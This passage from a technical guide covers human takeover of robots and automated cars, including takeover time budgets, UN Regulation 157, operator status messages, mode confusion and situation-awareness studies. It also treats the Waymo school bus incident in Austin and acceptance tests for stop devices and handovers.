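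Getting the robot working again can take far longer than the takeover. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study of remote maintenance at the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment in Britain, where interruptions during similar bolting work lasted from 12 seconds to over 10 minutes. Small misalignments caused most of them.

One operator's results are not enough to set a standard takeover time for robots. Some of the patterns found in cars probably carry over, but the times themselves are less likely to. People who hold something in their hands, receive only a visual signal or are taking over for the first time should be slower with any machine, and a few people will be much slower than the rest. Drivers, however, already sit in the vehicle, feel it move and use familiar controls, while a remote operator may have to find the right robot among twelve, pick a camera view and judge depth on a flat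 screen. Robot takeovers will therefore often take longer than car takeovers, although a simple task such as confirming a path could well be quicker.

### Communication delay

Delays in receiving the picture and sending the command both add to a remote operator's takeover time. If each delay is a quarter of a second (an invented but moderate figure), a vehicle at 60 km/h travels 8.3 metres in the combined half-second. The operator also sees the vehicle about 4 metres behind its real position, and may brake too late for a pedestrian who is closer than the picture shows.

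Delay slows an operator much more when the task needs fine corrections. With a noticeable lag, people tend to make a small movement, wait to see the result and then make the next one. If lining up a tool takes ten such corrections, a round trip of half a second adds 5 seconds, and a round trip of 2 seconds adds 20. The bolting system's network was designed for a delay of about a thousandth of a second, while Pagliara and colleagues mention multi-second delays in controlling robots in orbit or on other planets. Control techniques can keep the arm stable despite such delays, but they don't bring the picture to the operator any sooner.

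A designer who tests takeovers from the next room should therefore add the delay of the real link, including the longer delays when the connection is poor. If the delay varies widely, it is safer for the robot to stand still during the transfer.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets a legal takeover time for cars with automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car in its lane on motorway-type roads and let the driver look away. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the system needs the driver, it issues a *transition demand* and keeps driving. It must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. It slows down, generally at no more than 4 metres per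 second squared, and stops. A severe fault can make the manoeuvre start sooner.

Ten seconds is more than three times the average of 2.72 seconds, and most of the drivers in the experiments would have responded in time, but the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study would not have. Braking from 60 km/h at the regulation's limit takes about 4 seconds, so the car would have stopped roughly 14 seconds after the request and stood on the motorway for over 11 seconds before this driver responded.

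The comparison is somewhat unfair to the regulation because the drivers in that study had no deadline and no increasingly urgent warning. Many of the slow drivers would presumably respond faster once the seat began to vibrate. But even a driver who responds within ten seconds may not drive well at first, as the unsteady lane-keeping in Pampel and colleagues' experiment suggests. The ten-second limit is reasonable mainly because the car can act without the driver, and it would be too short if only the driver could prevent a crash.

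### Working out a time budget

The time between the request and the moment when the machine can no longer continue safely is the *time budget*. Multiplying it by the speed gives the distance at which the machine has to recognise that it needs help:

| Machine and speed | In 10 s | In 25.7 s |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 60 km/h | 167 m | 428 m |
| Car at 130 km/h | 361 m | 928 m |
| Mobile robot at 1.5 m/s | 15 m | 39 m |

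A car can request a takeover 928 metres before a motorway exit because the exit is on the map. It can't reliably recognise a lost tyre on the road from that distance, so it has to brake or swerve by itself.

The budget also has to leave time to act after the takeover. Liang and colleagues write this as:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

In the studies compared, recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. The buffer averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. One study tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below its chosen limit.

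A designer who adds this buffer to the average takeover time will leave many people short, because takeover times are not spread evenly around the average. Most people are fairly quick, and a few are very slow. Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions with a longer average have a wider spread. As an example, Liang and colleagues list an experiment by Li and colleagues from 2018, in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. The following figures assume that their times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times with a long tail of slow responses:

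| Takeovers completed in time | Takeover time to allow | With a 4 s buffer | Distance at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% (the average time) | 4.3 s | 8.3 s | 138 m |
| 95% | 7.8 s | 11.8 s | 197 m |
| 99% | 10.3 s | 14.3 s | 238 m |
| 99.9% | 14.0 s | 18.0 s | 300 m |

If the designer allows only the average time, 42% of the drivers use some of the buffer, and the slowest use all of it, which leaves them no time to steer or brake after taking control. These slowest drivers are also the most likely to need the buffer, since a driver who takes 8 seconds to respond is probably not well informed about the traffic. The designer should therefore base the time budget on the slow end of the distribution. In a service with 1,000 takeovers a day, even the time in the 99% row leaves ten late responses daily.

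No time budget is long enough for everyone, because an operator who has fainted never responds. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, and that very long budgets can make takeovers worse again, though they describe this relationship only in general terms. They suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adjusting the budget to it. That could help if the car can detect that the driver is holding a phone, but underestimating a slow driver's takeover time would leave that driver too little time, so the prediction should only be used to add time to a safe minimum.

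For many robots, the calculation is easier than for cars. The mobile robot in the table would cover 39 metres before the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study responded, but it can usually stop within a metre or two and wait, so a slow operator causes a delay rather than a danger. Takeover time becomes critical when waiting is itself dangerous, as with a drone on a low battery or a lift holding a patient in the air. The designer then has to work backwards from how long the robot can safely wait. If a drone can hover for 60 seconds and needs 40 seconds to reach a landing site and descend, the operator has 20 seconds to take over, including any delay on the link.

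When one operator looks after several robots, the time a request spends in the queue also reduces the time left to take over. In the earlier example with twelve robots, help began after 55 seconds on average, so the drone would have had to start its descent before the operator saw its request.

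## What the robot should tell the operator

A good message can shorten the part of a takeover in which operators work out which robot needs them, what is wrong and what to do, but it can't make them leave their previous task any faster. An alert such as "fault, assistance needed" lengthens that part, because the operator has to search cameras and logs for facts that the robot's software already had when it sent the alert.

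A robot's *status report* covers its mode, condition, surroundings, intentions and needs. Some of this belongs on the screen all the time, and some should appear only when the robot needs help.

### From levels of awareness to message content

Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating) translate fairly directly into message content. Suppose a robot that carries parts through a factory has stopped in front of what may be a puddle:

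| What the operator needs to know | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot is doing, and in which mode | Perceiving | Standing still in automatic mode, motors on |
| Why | Understanding | Possible liquid on the floor ahead |
| What it will do next | Anticipating | Take the longer route through hall B |
| How sure the software is | Understanding, anticipating | Unclear, may be a reflection |
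| What the robot needs | | Someone to check the floor camera |
| By when | | In 40 seconds, before it turns round |

The last two rows go beyond situation awareness, because an operator can fully understand the robot's situation and still not realise that anyone is expected to act.

A statement of confidence helps only if it is *calibrated*, meaning the software is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90%. The designer has to check this against past cases. Where there are too few cases to check, reporting "unclear" is more honest than reporting a percentage.

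Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a similar scheme in 2014, the *Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency* model. An agent here is a robot or program that makes decisions, and transparency is how well an operator can follow those decisions. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (Senaratne, Tian and colleagues, 2025) summarises the model's three levels. The agent conveys its current goals and actions at the first level, its reasoning at the second, and its predictions, with their uncertainty, at the third.

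Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with 30 people who directed unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a program recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative, and in three of the eight missions it was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. People performed better and trusted the program more when it disclosed more, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. In most of the experiments that van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir later reviewed, disclosing more improved awareness or performance without adding to workload.

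These results mainly concern operators judging a proposal with time to read the reasons for it. They are weaker evidence for showing a full explanation to someone who has 20 seconds to rescue a drone. The model also describes the agent's reasoning rather than the operator's task, so a designer who follows it closely could still leave out the request and the deadline.

### Mode confusion

*Mode confusion* occurs when an operator believes a machine is in one mode but it is in another. The operator's next input then has an unexpected effect.

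The standard example is an Airbus A320 that flew into a mountain near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, killing 87 people. One knob in the cockpit set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. Investigators thought the pilots might have tried to set an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in rate mode, where the same setting meant 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as fast as they would have intended. The investigators could not prove this, but the design clearly allowed the mistake.

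The lever that shut down the Predator's engine had a similar flaw. On a factory floor, the most common version of this problem is probably people assuming that a motionless robot is switched off when it is only waiting for a part. "Waiting for part, will move when it arrives" is therefore a better label than "Idle", because the operator then knows what could set the arm in motion.

Mode changes that operators didn't request are especially easy to miss, because operators have no memory of making them. In the mixed-initiative trials by Chiou and colleagues, an operator who missed a switch made by the software would have been moving a joystick that no longer steered the robot. The display should therefore show the mode and the current controller in words, always in the same place, and a sound or vibration should signal when the software changes either of them. Removing a mode altogether is better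 still, because operators can't then confuse it with another.

### Measuring what operators know

An assessor who wants to know whether a display works can interrupt the operator with questions or ask for a self-assessment afterwards.

The best-known method of the first kind is the *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter stops the task without warning, blanks the display and asks the operator questions at all three levels, such as where the robot was, whether it was getting closer and which room it would enter next. The experimenter then compares the answers with what was happening. In the *Situational Awareness Rating Technique* (SART), people rate their own attention and understanding after the task.

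Senaratne and colleagues describe the weaknesses of both freezing the task to ask operators questions and having operators rate themselves. Freezing the task doesn't suit real work that nobody can safely interrupt, and the questions may alert people to things they would otherwise have ignored. Self-ratings depend on memory, and people judge themselves against their own past experience rather than what the task required. Operators also can't report what they don't know they have missed.

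Neither method tracks awareness from second to second. Senaratne and colleagues also discuss *SA latency*, the delay between the moment the robot needs help and the moment the operator recognises this. It suits handovers well because it isolates the part of takeover time that a better message can shorten. However, the experimenter must determine when the need began, which is easy with a staged fault and much harder with a robot that is slowly getting lost.

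### A headset compared with a phone

*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) compared self-ratings with freeze questions in a test of augmented reality. Thirty people searched a cluttered room with a four-legged robot, which went ahead of them and marked the tables where they had to solve a puzzle. Half followed the robot on a phone map. The other half saw the same information in a headset, which drew the robot's planned path on the floor and, above the robot, a red sphere that stayed visible through obstacles.

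The researchers stopped the task three times and asked six questions each time, three about the robot and three about the surroundings. At the first stop, 13 of the 15 headset users knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 phone users. The groups did not differ significantly on the other two questions about perceiving the robot, one because it was too easy and the other because people could hear the robot nearby. Headset users did not understand or anticipate the robot's movements any better than phone users, and the two groups did not differ in workload.

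The evidence for even the one benefit is fairly weak. By the researchers' chi-square test, a difference as large as 13 of 15 against 7 of 15 would arise by chance 2% of the time. An exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 5%, and this question had the strongest result of the three.

Headset users were no better than phone users at noticing a toy car that shot across their path, an obstacle at head height or a stranger looking at a phone. Eye tracking shows that this was because both groups spent about 30% of their viewing time on the physical room. Phone users spent 65% on the screen, while headset users spent 35% on the small map in the corner of their view and 28% on the graphics drawn over the room.

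In their self-ratings, headset users agreed less that the display had drawn their attention away from the room, and were slightly more confident that they would notice something unexpected. Both differences were of borderline statistical significance. On their own, they would suggest that the headset made people more aware of their surroundings, but the answers to the freeze questions don't support that.

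All participants wore the headset, which narrowed their view, and a researcher secretly steered the robot so that every run was alike. Qu and colleagues suggest that experienced users might learn to follow the floor graphics without looking directly at them. For now, their advice to use such graphics sparingly seems sensible, particularly where forklifts pass.

### Scores that summarise the surroundings

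A remote operator can't look around the room, so a summary of the surroundings may be more useful. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, gave operators of a wheeled robot three scores from 0 to 1. The scores measured signs of human activity (such as scattered belongings), radiation, and noise in the laser scanner that could disable automatic navigation. When a score rose, the operator heard a warning sound.

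The operators had five minutes to find victims in a mock disaster area while also comparing pairs of 3D shapes, a task meant to distract them. They could switch between automatic navigation and manual driving at any time. Each person did one run with the scores and one without. Sixteen people took part, but the analysis covers 14 because one hadn't followed the instructions and another refused to use automatic navigation, saying she had "zero trust in any robot system".

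With the scores, people switched modes sooner after the situation changed (p = 0.040, r = 0.57). They also reported a lower workload (p = 0.007, r = 0.72) and more trust in their own understanding of the situation (p = 0.031, r = 0.58). The effect size r ranges from 0 to 1, and the researchers consider values above 0.5 strong. But the scores didn't significantly increase the number of victims found, the share of robots that got back in time or the accuracy on the shape task.

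Ruan and colleagues ran twelve statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. The strictest common correction would require a p-value below 0.0042, which none of their results meets. The study fairly describes itself as exploratory. The sound also complicates the findings, because it may have prompted people to switch even if they never read the scores. It slowed some people down, since they waited for the three-second warning to finish before acting. Three seconds is longer than the average takeover time in the driving experiments.

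The scores may also have changed which mode people chose. Operators who distrusted the system mostly drove it themselves when they could see the scores, but mostly left it in automatic mode when they couldn't, perhaps because they felt even less able to drive by hand. Desai and colleagues also reported in 2013 that giving people a running indication of a robot's confidence while its reliability varied changed when they took control, independently of how much they trusted the robot. Operators who seem too reluctant to take over may therefore need better information more than reassurance.

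### How the level of automation affects awareness

The more work a robot does itself, the more its display must do to keep the operator aware of the situation. In 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley had people supervise a simulated telerobot, a robot operated from a distance, at several levels of automation. High levels gave the best performance and the lowest workload while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had worked at intermediate levels had better situation awareness and controlled the robot better manually.

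Onnasch and colleagues found the same trade-off in 2014 when they combined 18 experiments from various fields. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it harmed situation awareness and performance after a failure. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. The trade-off may not be universal, because Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2020 that they did not find it among professional operators in nuclear power plant simulators, who have much more training than the volunteers in most laboratory studies.

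That boundary matters to anyone who writes a robot's requests for help. "Pallet ahead, gap of 85 centimetres on the left" helps the operator analyse the situation, while "Press OK to pass on the left" only asks them to approve a choice the robot has already made. The second message is quicker to answer, but an operator who handles dozens of such requests a day may stop checking the gap. At least where a wrong choice could hurt somebody, a message can offer actions without recommending one.

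### When more information does harm

Senaratne and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, interviewed 16 people who regularly work with robots. Based on these interviews, they argue that what an operator needs to know depends on the surroundings, the task and what the robot can do by itself. They dispute the common assumption among designers that operators should know everything at all times. For example, a robot that is working well on an easy route may need almost no attention.

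The framework compares what the operator knows with what the operator needs to know at that moment. Awareness can be lost, late, inaccurate or incomplete. It can also be excessive, and an operator who follows irrelevant details may become overloaded or intervene unnecessarily. Sixteen interviews can show that these problems occur, but not how often they occur.

Too many alerts cause *alarm fatigue*, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found in 1995 that most people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are true. Most requests from Crockett and colleagues' maze robot would have been unnecessary, so by that measure its operators would ignore more than half of them, including some of the necessary ones. A louder alarm might get more answers for a while, but just as many of the requests would be unnecessary.

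Information can also make people trust a robot too much. In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, all 26 participants followed a guide robot during a staged fire, although the robot had earlier led half of them to a meeting room by a wrong or roundabout route. A fluent explanation on a screen may have a similar effect. If the software has misidentified an object, the explanation makes the mistake look well reasoned, so the operator also needs to see the camera image the software used.

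For these reasons, routine status should stay visible but silent. A sound is justified when the software changes the mode, when the robot is about to move near people, and when the robot needs the operator to respond. The sound should stop as soon as the operator responds. If the robot can predict a problem, such as a battery that won't last the trip, it can send the request early and mark it as not urgent.

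### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. On an undivided road like this one, Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for a bus doing this. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what happened from video.

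An empty Waymo car travelling in the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

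The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the investigators' findings. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause and still describes its account as preliminary. The NTSB doesn't explain what the agent could see, how long the agent took to answer or whether the screen offered any answer besides yes and no.

The wording combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. It covers only what the agent sees, not what the car would do next. An agent who read "if you answer No, the car will drive past" might have looked again. The wording also omits what the car had detected, such as a stop arm, which would have shown the agent where to look.

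It also doesn't reflect that a wrong "No" is worse than a wrong "Yes". A wrong "Yes" makes an empty car wait briefly, while a wrong "No" sends it past children who may step into the road. The answer also describes only one moment, and a bus can switch its lights on a second later. A flashing light may even be dark in a single video frame, although nothing published shows that this happened here.

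A better request to the agent would have been "The car has stopped for a possible school bus. Can you see red lights or a stop arm?" The agent could then have chosen from "yes, stay stopped", "no, drive past" and "can't tell, stay stopped".

### Waymo's position and the later investigations

Waymo regards its remote staff as advisers. Waymo (2024) describes a car that evaluates the human's input and may stay where it is if its software judges that to be safest. Waymo (2025) adds that the car doesn't rely solely on the agent and is in control at all times. It also reports that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD audited the remote assistance programme and found that it followed industry best practice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), posted five weeks after the incident, defends the same view. The news site Futurism quotes its central point, that the system can "use or reject" the advice.

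In Austin, the system used the agent's answer about the signals. The ability to reject a wrong answer helps only if the software has enough evidence of its own to do so, and a car that requests help identifying what is in front of it may well lack that evidence. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a person who supplies the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even if someone else is formally in charge. The Austin agent's answer fits that description, since the car apparently moved off because of it.

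But the agent can't be the cause of every violation in the series. In an earlier case described by the American road safety regulator NHTSA, a Waymo car also stopped at first, then drove round the front of a school bus and past students getting off. Waymo traced some incidents to a software fault that let cars slow or stop for a bus and then continue, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo updated the software in November 2025, two months before the incident on East Oltorf Street, and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

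On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether that fix was adequate, because most of the violations came after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, although a citation requires a camera or a witness. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer claims that its cars have a better safety record around school buses than human drivers and notes that there were no collisions. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates very roughly that the cars commit such violations perhaps ten times as often as people do. The two claims are based on different measures, since a violation seldom ends in a collision.

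### Whether one answer should release a stop

One person's answer is enough to keep a robot stopped, because a wrong answer is unlikely to do much harm. Setting the robot moving again requires more support than one person's answer.

Suppose that 20 times a day a fleet asks whether a bus is loading when it is, and agents wrongly answer "No" once in 200 cases (both figures are invented). If one answer is enough, about 37 cars a year drive past a loading bus. If two agents must agree and their mistakes are independent, this falls to one car every five or six years. But if one mistake in ten comes from something both agents share, such as a dark picture or a badly worded question, almost four cars a year still drive past. Two-channel stop circuits have the same limitation when a single event can disable both channels.

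A different kind of evidence is therefore more useful than a second agent's reading of the same image. The car could treat an agent's "No" as permission to move only if its own sensors have also detected the stop arms folding in, or have a clear view and detect no stop arms. If the sensor data contradicts the agent's answer, the car would stay put and a second agent would get a differently worded question. On East Oltorf Street, this would probably have kept the car waiting until the students were on board, if its sensors could recognise a stop arm.

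Under this rule, a car could wait indefinitely beside a broken-down bus with a jammed stop arm, so an agent needs some way to override the sensors, preferably after a minimum wait and with a second person's approval. Extra checks also add to the agents' workload. Futurism reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time, or one for every 44 of the recalled cars. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that discussed the San Francisco blackout, warns that delays can spiral when requests exceed the capacity of remote assistance. It makes sense to reserve the stricter rule for stops that protect people, and to accept a single answer on whether a cardboard box is safe to drive around.

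Outsiders can't tell how burdensome the stricter rule would be. Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

### Rewriting "fault, assistance needed"

A warehouse robot has stopped in front of a pallet. It can't back away because the scanner that detects people behind it has failed, and it is standing in front of a fire door. The operator, who looks after a dozen robots from another building, sees "fault, assistance needed". The message could instead read as follows:

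| Line on the screen | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| Robot 7 is blocking the fire door in aisle 12. Rear scanner has failed. | Gives the robot, the place, the urgency and the cause |
| Automatic mode. Standing still, motors on. | Shows that the robot could still move |
| Pallet ahead: certain. People behind: unknown. | Separates what the software knows from what the operator has to check |
| Stays here until someone answers. Request goes to the floor supervisor in 30 seconds. | Gives the next action and the deadline |
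| Buttons: "Hold to reverse", "Send someone", "Can't tell" | Names the result of each answer |

At a normal reading speed of about four words a second, the whole message takes about 12 seconds to read, but the first line takes less than four. That line has to give the operator enough information to decide whether to stop all other work. The view from the aisle's ceiling camera should open next to it, since finding the right camera could easily take longer than reading the text.

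The message leaves out the error code, which belongs in the log because it is useful to the technician who replaces the scanner but not to the operator. It also leaves out percentages. The operator would do the same thing whether the software was 97% or 99% sure of the pallet, and needs to know only that the software has no information about the space behind the robot.

If nobody answers, the robot stays where it is. Blocking a fire door is bad, but reversing blindly into someone would be worse, and the supervisor can walk over. In an actual fire, staying put might no longer be safer, so the alarm system should report the fire to the robot and on the operator's screen.

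"Hold to reverse" lets the operator withdraw permission at any moment, instead of giving it once in a single answer. The robot moves slowly, and only while the operator holds the button down and watches the camera. It also has to stop if the radio link drops or the picture freezes. If the camera doesn't show the floor behind the robot, the operator can choose "Can't tell", which keeps the robot still and sends somebody to look.

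A small freeze test can check the wording. The designer shows operators the message for four seconds, blanks the screen and asks which robot needs help, what is wrong and what happens if they do nothing. The third answer is on the fourth line of the message, so many operators will probably get it wrong. If they do, the designer should move that line up, even if the cause of the fault then appears lower down.

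## Testing the stop and the handover

An assessor deciding whether to accept a robot should write down the expected result of each test before anyone runs it. Otherwise, the assessor may pass a robot that rolls on for half a metre, out of relief that it stopped at all. ISO's 2020 test methods for personal care robots likewise include an apparatus, a procedure and pass/fail criteria for each test.

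| Test | What to record | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every stop device in every mode | Device, mode, load, speed, which machines stopped | A machine the device should stop keeps moving, or the wrong one stops |
| Stopping time and distance | Time from trigger to standstill, furthest point reached | Any run exceeds the limit |
| Broken wires, flat batteries, lost links | Time from fault to standstill, fault message | The robot moves for longer than allowed, or restarts with the fault present |
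| Stops in the middle of a task | Movement after the stop, state of the load, contacts | Continued movement, a dropped load, a fall or a collision |
| Restart attempts | Each action tried, any movement | Movement without a separate start command |
| Unanswered requests | Time from request to safe state, final position | A missed deadline or an unsafe stopping place |
| Two people claiming control | Who had control, whose commands the robot followed | The robot follows both, moves with nobody in control, or a screen names the wrong person |
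| Surprise takeovers | Time to first effective action, what the operator did, outcome | A response after the time limit, or one that makes things worse |

A single failure is enough to reject the machine until somebody has found the cause, fixed it and repeated every test the repair could affect. Operators differ, so the takeover results need statistical analysis. During the machine tests, nobody should be where the robot could hit or fall on them. The assessor also needs a separate way to stop the robot, because the stop under test may not work.

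### Every stop device in every mode

The assessor tests every button, pendant, enabling device, gate switch, light curtain, scanner and wireless handset, and the spoken stop if there is one. Each must be tested in every mode, including automatic, manual, remote and any recovery mode that the robot enters after a fault. Testing only in automatic mode is not enough because many accidents happen during programming and maintenance, according to an old OSHA guideline.

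Some devices are designed to work only in certain modes. If a gate switch works only in automatic mode, the assessor has to test the enabling switch that protects a technician in manual mode, once by releasing it and once by squeezing it all the way.

Testing ten stop devices in three modes, each with and without a load, takes 60 stops. At three minutes each, that is three hours, so leaving out a few buttons saves little time. The neighbouring machines should also be running during the tests, to show whether a button stops the wrong one.

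### Stopping time and distance

COVR's *Maintain safe distance* (2021), a test protocol from a European robot-safety project, describes how to measure a protective stop on a robot arm with a fixed base. The assessor attaches a wire encoder, which measures how far the arm pulls out a wire, and uses an actuator to trip the scanner or light curtain as a person would. After an hour's warm-up, the robot runs its final program with its real tools and workpieces, at the highest expected load and speed.

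The worst moment for a stop depends on the arm's speed and posture, and nobody can identify it beforehand. The assessor therefore triggers stops at widely spaced points along the path, then at closer intervals around the most critical section. COVR recommends ten repeats of each test and gives an example that shows why. The sensor detects a person 1.85 metres along the measuring line, and the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second:

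| Run | Stopping time | Arm's final position | Distance needed for the person | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 s | 0.81 m | 1.034 m | 1.844 m | Pass |
| 2 | 0.53 s | 0.80 m | 1.098 m | 1.898 m | Fail |
| 10 | 0.51 s | 0.82 m | 1.066 m | 1.886 m | Fail |

The distance needed for the person includes 0.25 metres for reaching past the sensor and for uncertainty about their position. In run 2, the arm travelled a centimetre less before stopping than in run 1 but took 0.04 seconds longer to stop, during which the person came 6.4 centimetres closer. An assessor who did only one run would have accepted this installation. The protocol uses the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, so an assessor today should take the distance formula from the 2024 edition but can measure the stop in the same way.

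If no safety function limits the speed, COVR requires tests at the robot's maximum speed. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model has no fixed path to test along, so the assessor has to try stops throughout the workspace, at the highest speed that the safety functions allow.

Manufacturers publish stopping data for their robots. Epson's *Appendix B* gives emergency stop times and distances at 33%, 66% and 100% of speed. For category 1 stops, Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* uses the same three percentages for speed and load, and measures the shoulder and elbow during downward movements, when gravity works against the brakes. These figures help integrators plan the layout, but they can't include the delay of a scanner or relay added later.

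The robot's own log may also miss part of the delay, because the controller can start timing only when the signal reaches it. NIST, the US standards institute, used an independent measurement system to test software that stops and restarts a robot arm according to how close people are. For a mobile robot, a camera and marks on the floor may be enough. If the camera records 240 frames a second, a robot driving at 1.5 metres per second moves about 6 millimetres between frames.

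### Broken wires, flat batteries and lost links

To test a stop button, an electrician first disconnects one channel at the button's terminals, which should stop the robot at once. The electrician then bridges that channel with a wire so that it carries current whether or not the button is pressed. Pressing the button should still stop the robot through the other channel, and the safety module should then block a restart. Pressing and releasing a second button must not clear the fault. Buttons wired in series may well fail this last check, for the reason given earlier.

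To test a wireless stop, the assessor removes the handset's battery while the robot drives at full speed, and compares the time to standstill with the watchdog's timeout plus the braking time. The robot must stay still when the battery goes back in. A nearly flat battery needs a separate test because a weak transmitter may lose messages at random instead of ceasing to transmit.

The assessor should also freeze the main software while the robot is moving and then press the stop button. If a learned model runs on its own computer, unplugging that computer tests what the robot does with the actions still in its queue.

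### Stops in the middle of a task

An idle robot with an empty gripper is easy to stop. The harder tests stop it several times in each stage of a task, while it is reaching, grasping, lifting, carrying and putting down an object. The experiments with vision-language-action models suggest that a robot that stops reliably while reaching for a bottle may not stop reliably while holding it.

Observation should continue after the robot has come to rest, since suction cups may not let go of a load until a minute later.

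The assessor can also test the rescue of a trapped person by placing a padded dummy between the arm and a fixture and asking a worker from the next cell to free it. If the worker has to look for a key, a second pendant or a colleague who knows the procedure, the installation isn't ready, even if the arm stopped on time.

### Restart attempts

After each stop, the assessor should try everything that might restart the robot by mistake, including pulling out the stop button, closing the gate, switching the power off and on, restoring a lost link, taping down the reset button, and sending a new job from the fleet software. Someone should also press start at a second control station. If the robot accepts spoken commands, the assessor should talk near the microphone to check that ordinary words don't end a stop.

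If a protective stop resets automatically, the tester places a dummy between the light curtain and the robot. The robot fails the test if it starts once the curtain is clear.

### Unanswered requests and rival operators

A handover request can fail because the operator is absent, acknowledges it but does nothing, or takes control and then lets go. Each case needs its own test. For example, software that cancels the deadline on acknowledgement can handle an absent operator but will wait forever for one who acknowledges the request and then does nothing. The assessor should also send requests from the whole fleet at once, with the number of operators who will be on duty.

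To test competing claims to control, two people press "take control" at almost the same moment, one at a desk and the other beside the robot, and then steer in opposite directions. A fault may appear only when the two commands arrive a few thousandths of a second apart. People can't time that on purpose, but a script can send thousands of such pairs overnight to a robot with its motors off. Whoever gets control, both people must still be able to stop the robot.

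### Surprise takeovers

The assessor should test the people who will do the job, including the night shift and the newest recruit, not the engineers who built the robot. These operators should be busy with their usual second task when the takeover request arrives. The assessor records the takeover time and how long the operator needs to regain steady control. A short question afterwards, as in the freeze tests described earlier, shows whether the operator understood the situation or merely reacted quickly.

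A common objection is that people in a trial expect the request and so respond faster than they would at work. The driving experiments described earlier support this, since people took over faster the second time than the first. But that difference can't be used to correct trial results, because participants knew they were in an experiment even at the first takeover.

Counting only each person's first takeover removes the effect of practice. To make operators less likely to expect a takeover request, the assessor can get their agreement that an unannounced drill may happen in the next three months, then pick a shift at random. The drill should use a harmless situation, such as a robot that is already standing still, and a supervisor should be ready to step in. Once the robot is in service, the assessor can compare response times to real requests with those from the trial, and lengthen the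 time budget if operators respond more slowly to real requests.

Operators in a trial will always have some expectation of a handover request, and nobody can stage a true emergency. Failing an announced trial is still a good reason to reject a system, because if operators who are waiting for the request miss the deadline, those who have stopped thinking about the robot are unlikely to do better.

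### How many trials are enough

If a stop fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the assessor needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small values of *p*, this gives roughly *n* = 3/*p*. No failure in 300 trials therefore supports only a failure rate below about 1%, and a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. A single failure makes the same claim much more expensive:

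| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The trials have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the stop. Pressing one button 300 times with the arm in the same posture provides almost no evidence about how the stop works in other postures.

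The top row also applies to people. If 59 randomly chosen operators all meet the time limit, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the operators in the group they were drawn from would meet it. Each person counts once, so six operators who each perform ten takeovers are a sample of six. If a site has only 12 operators, the assessor can test all of them but will learn little about the people the site hires next year.

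This is a demanding test even for a good system. If 99% of operators can meet the limit, the chance that all 59 in the sample do is only 55%. A plan with 93 operators that allows one miss raises the chance of passing to 76%. The assessor has to choose the plan before testing starts. If only 95% of operators can meet the limit, adding another 34 people after seeing one miss in the first 59 raises the risk of accepting the system from 5% to about 7.5%.

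### Why tests can't prove an hourly failure rate

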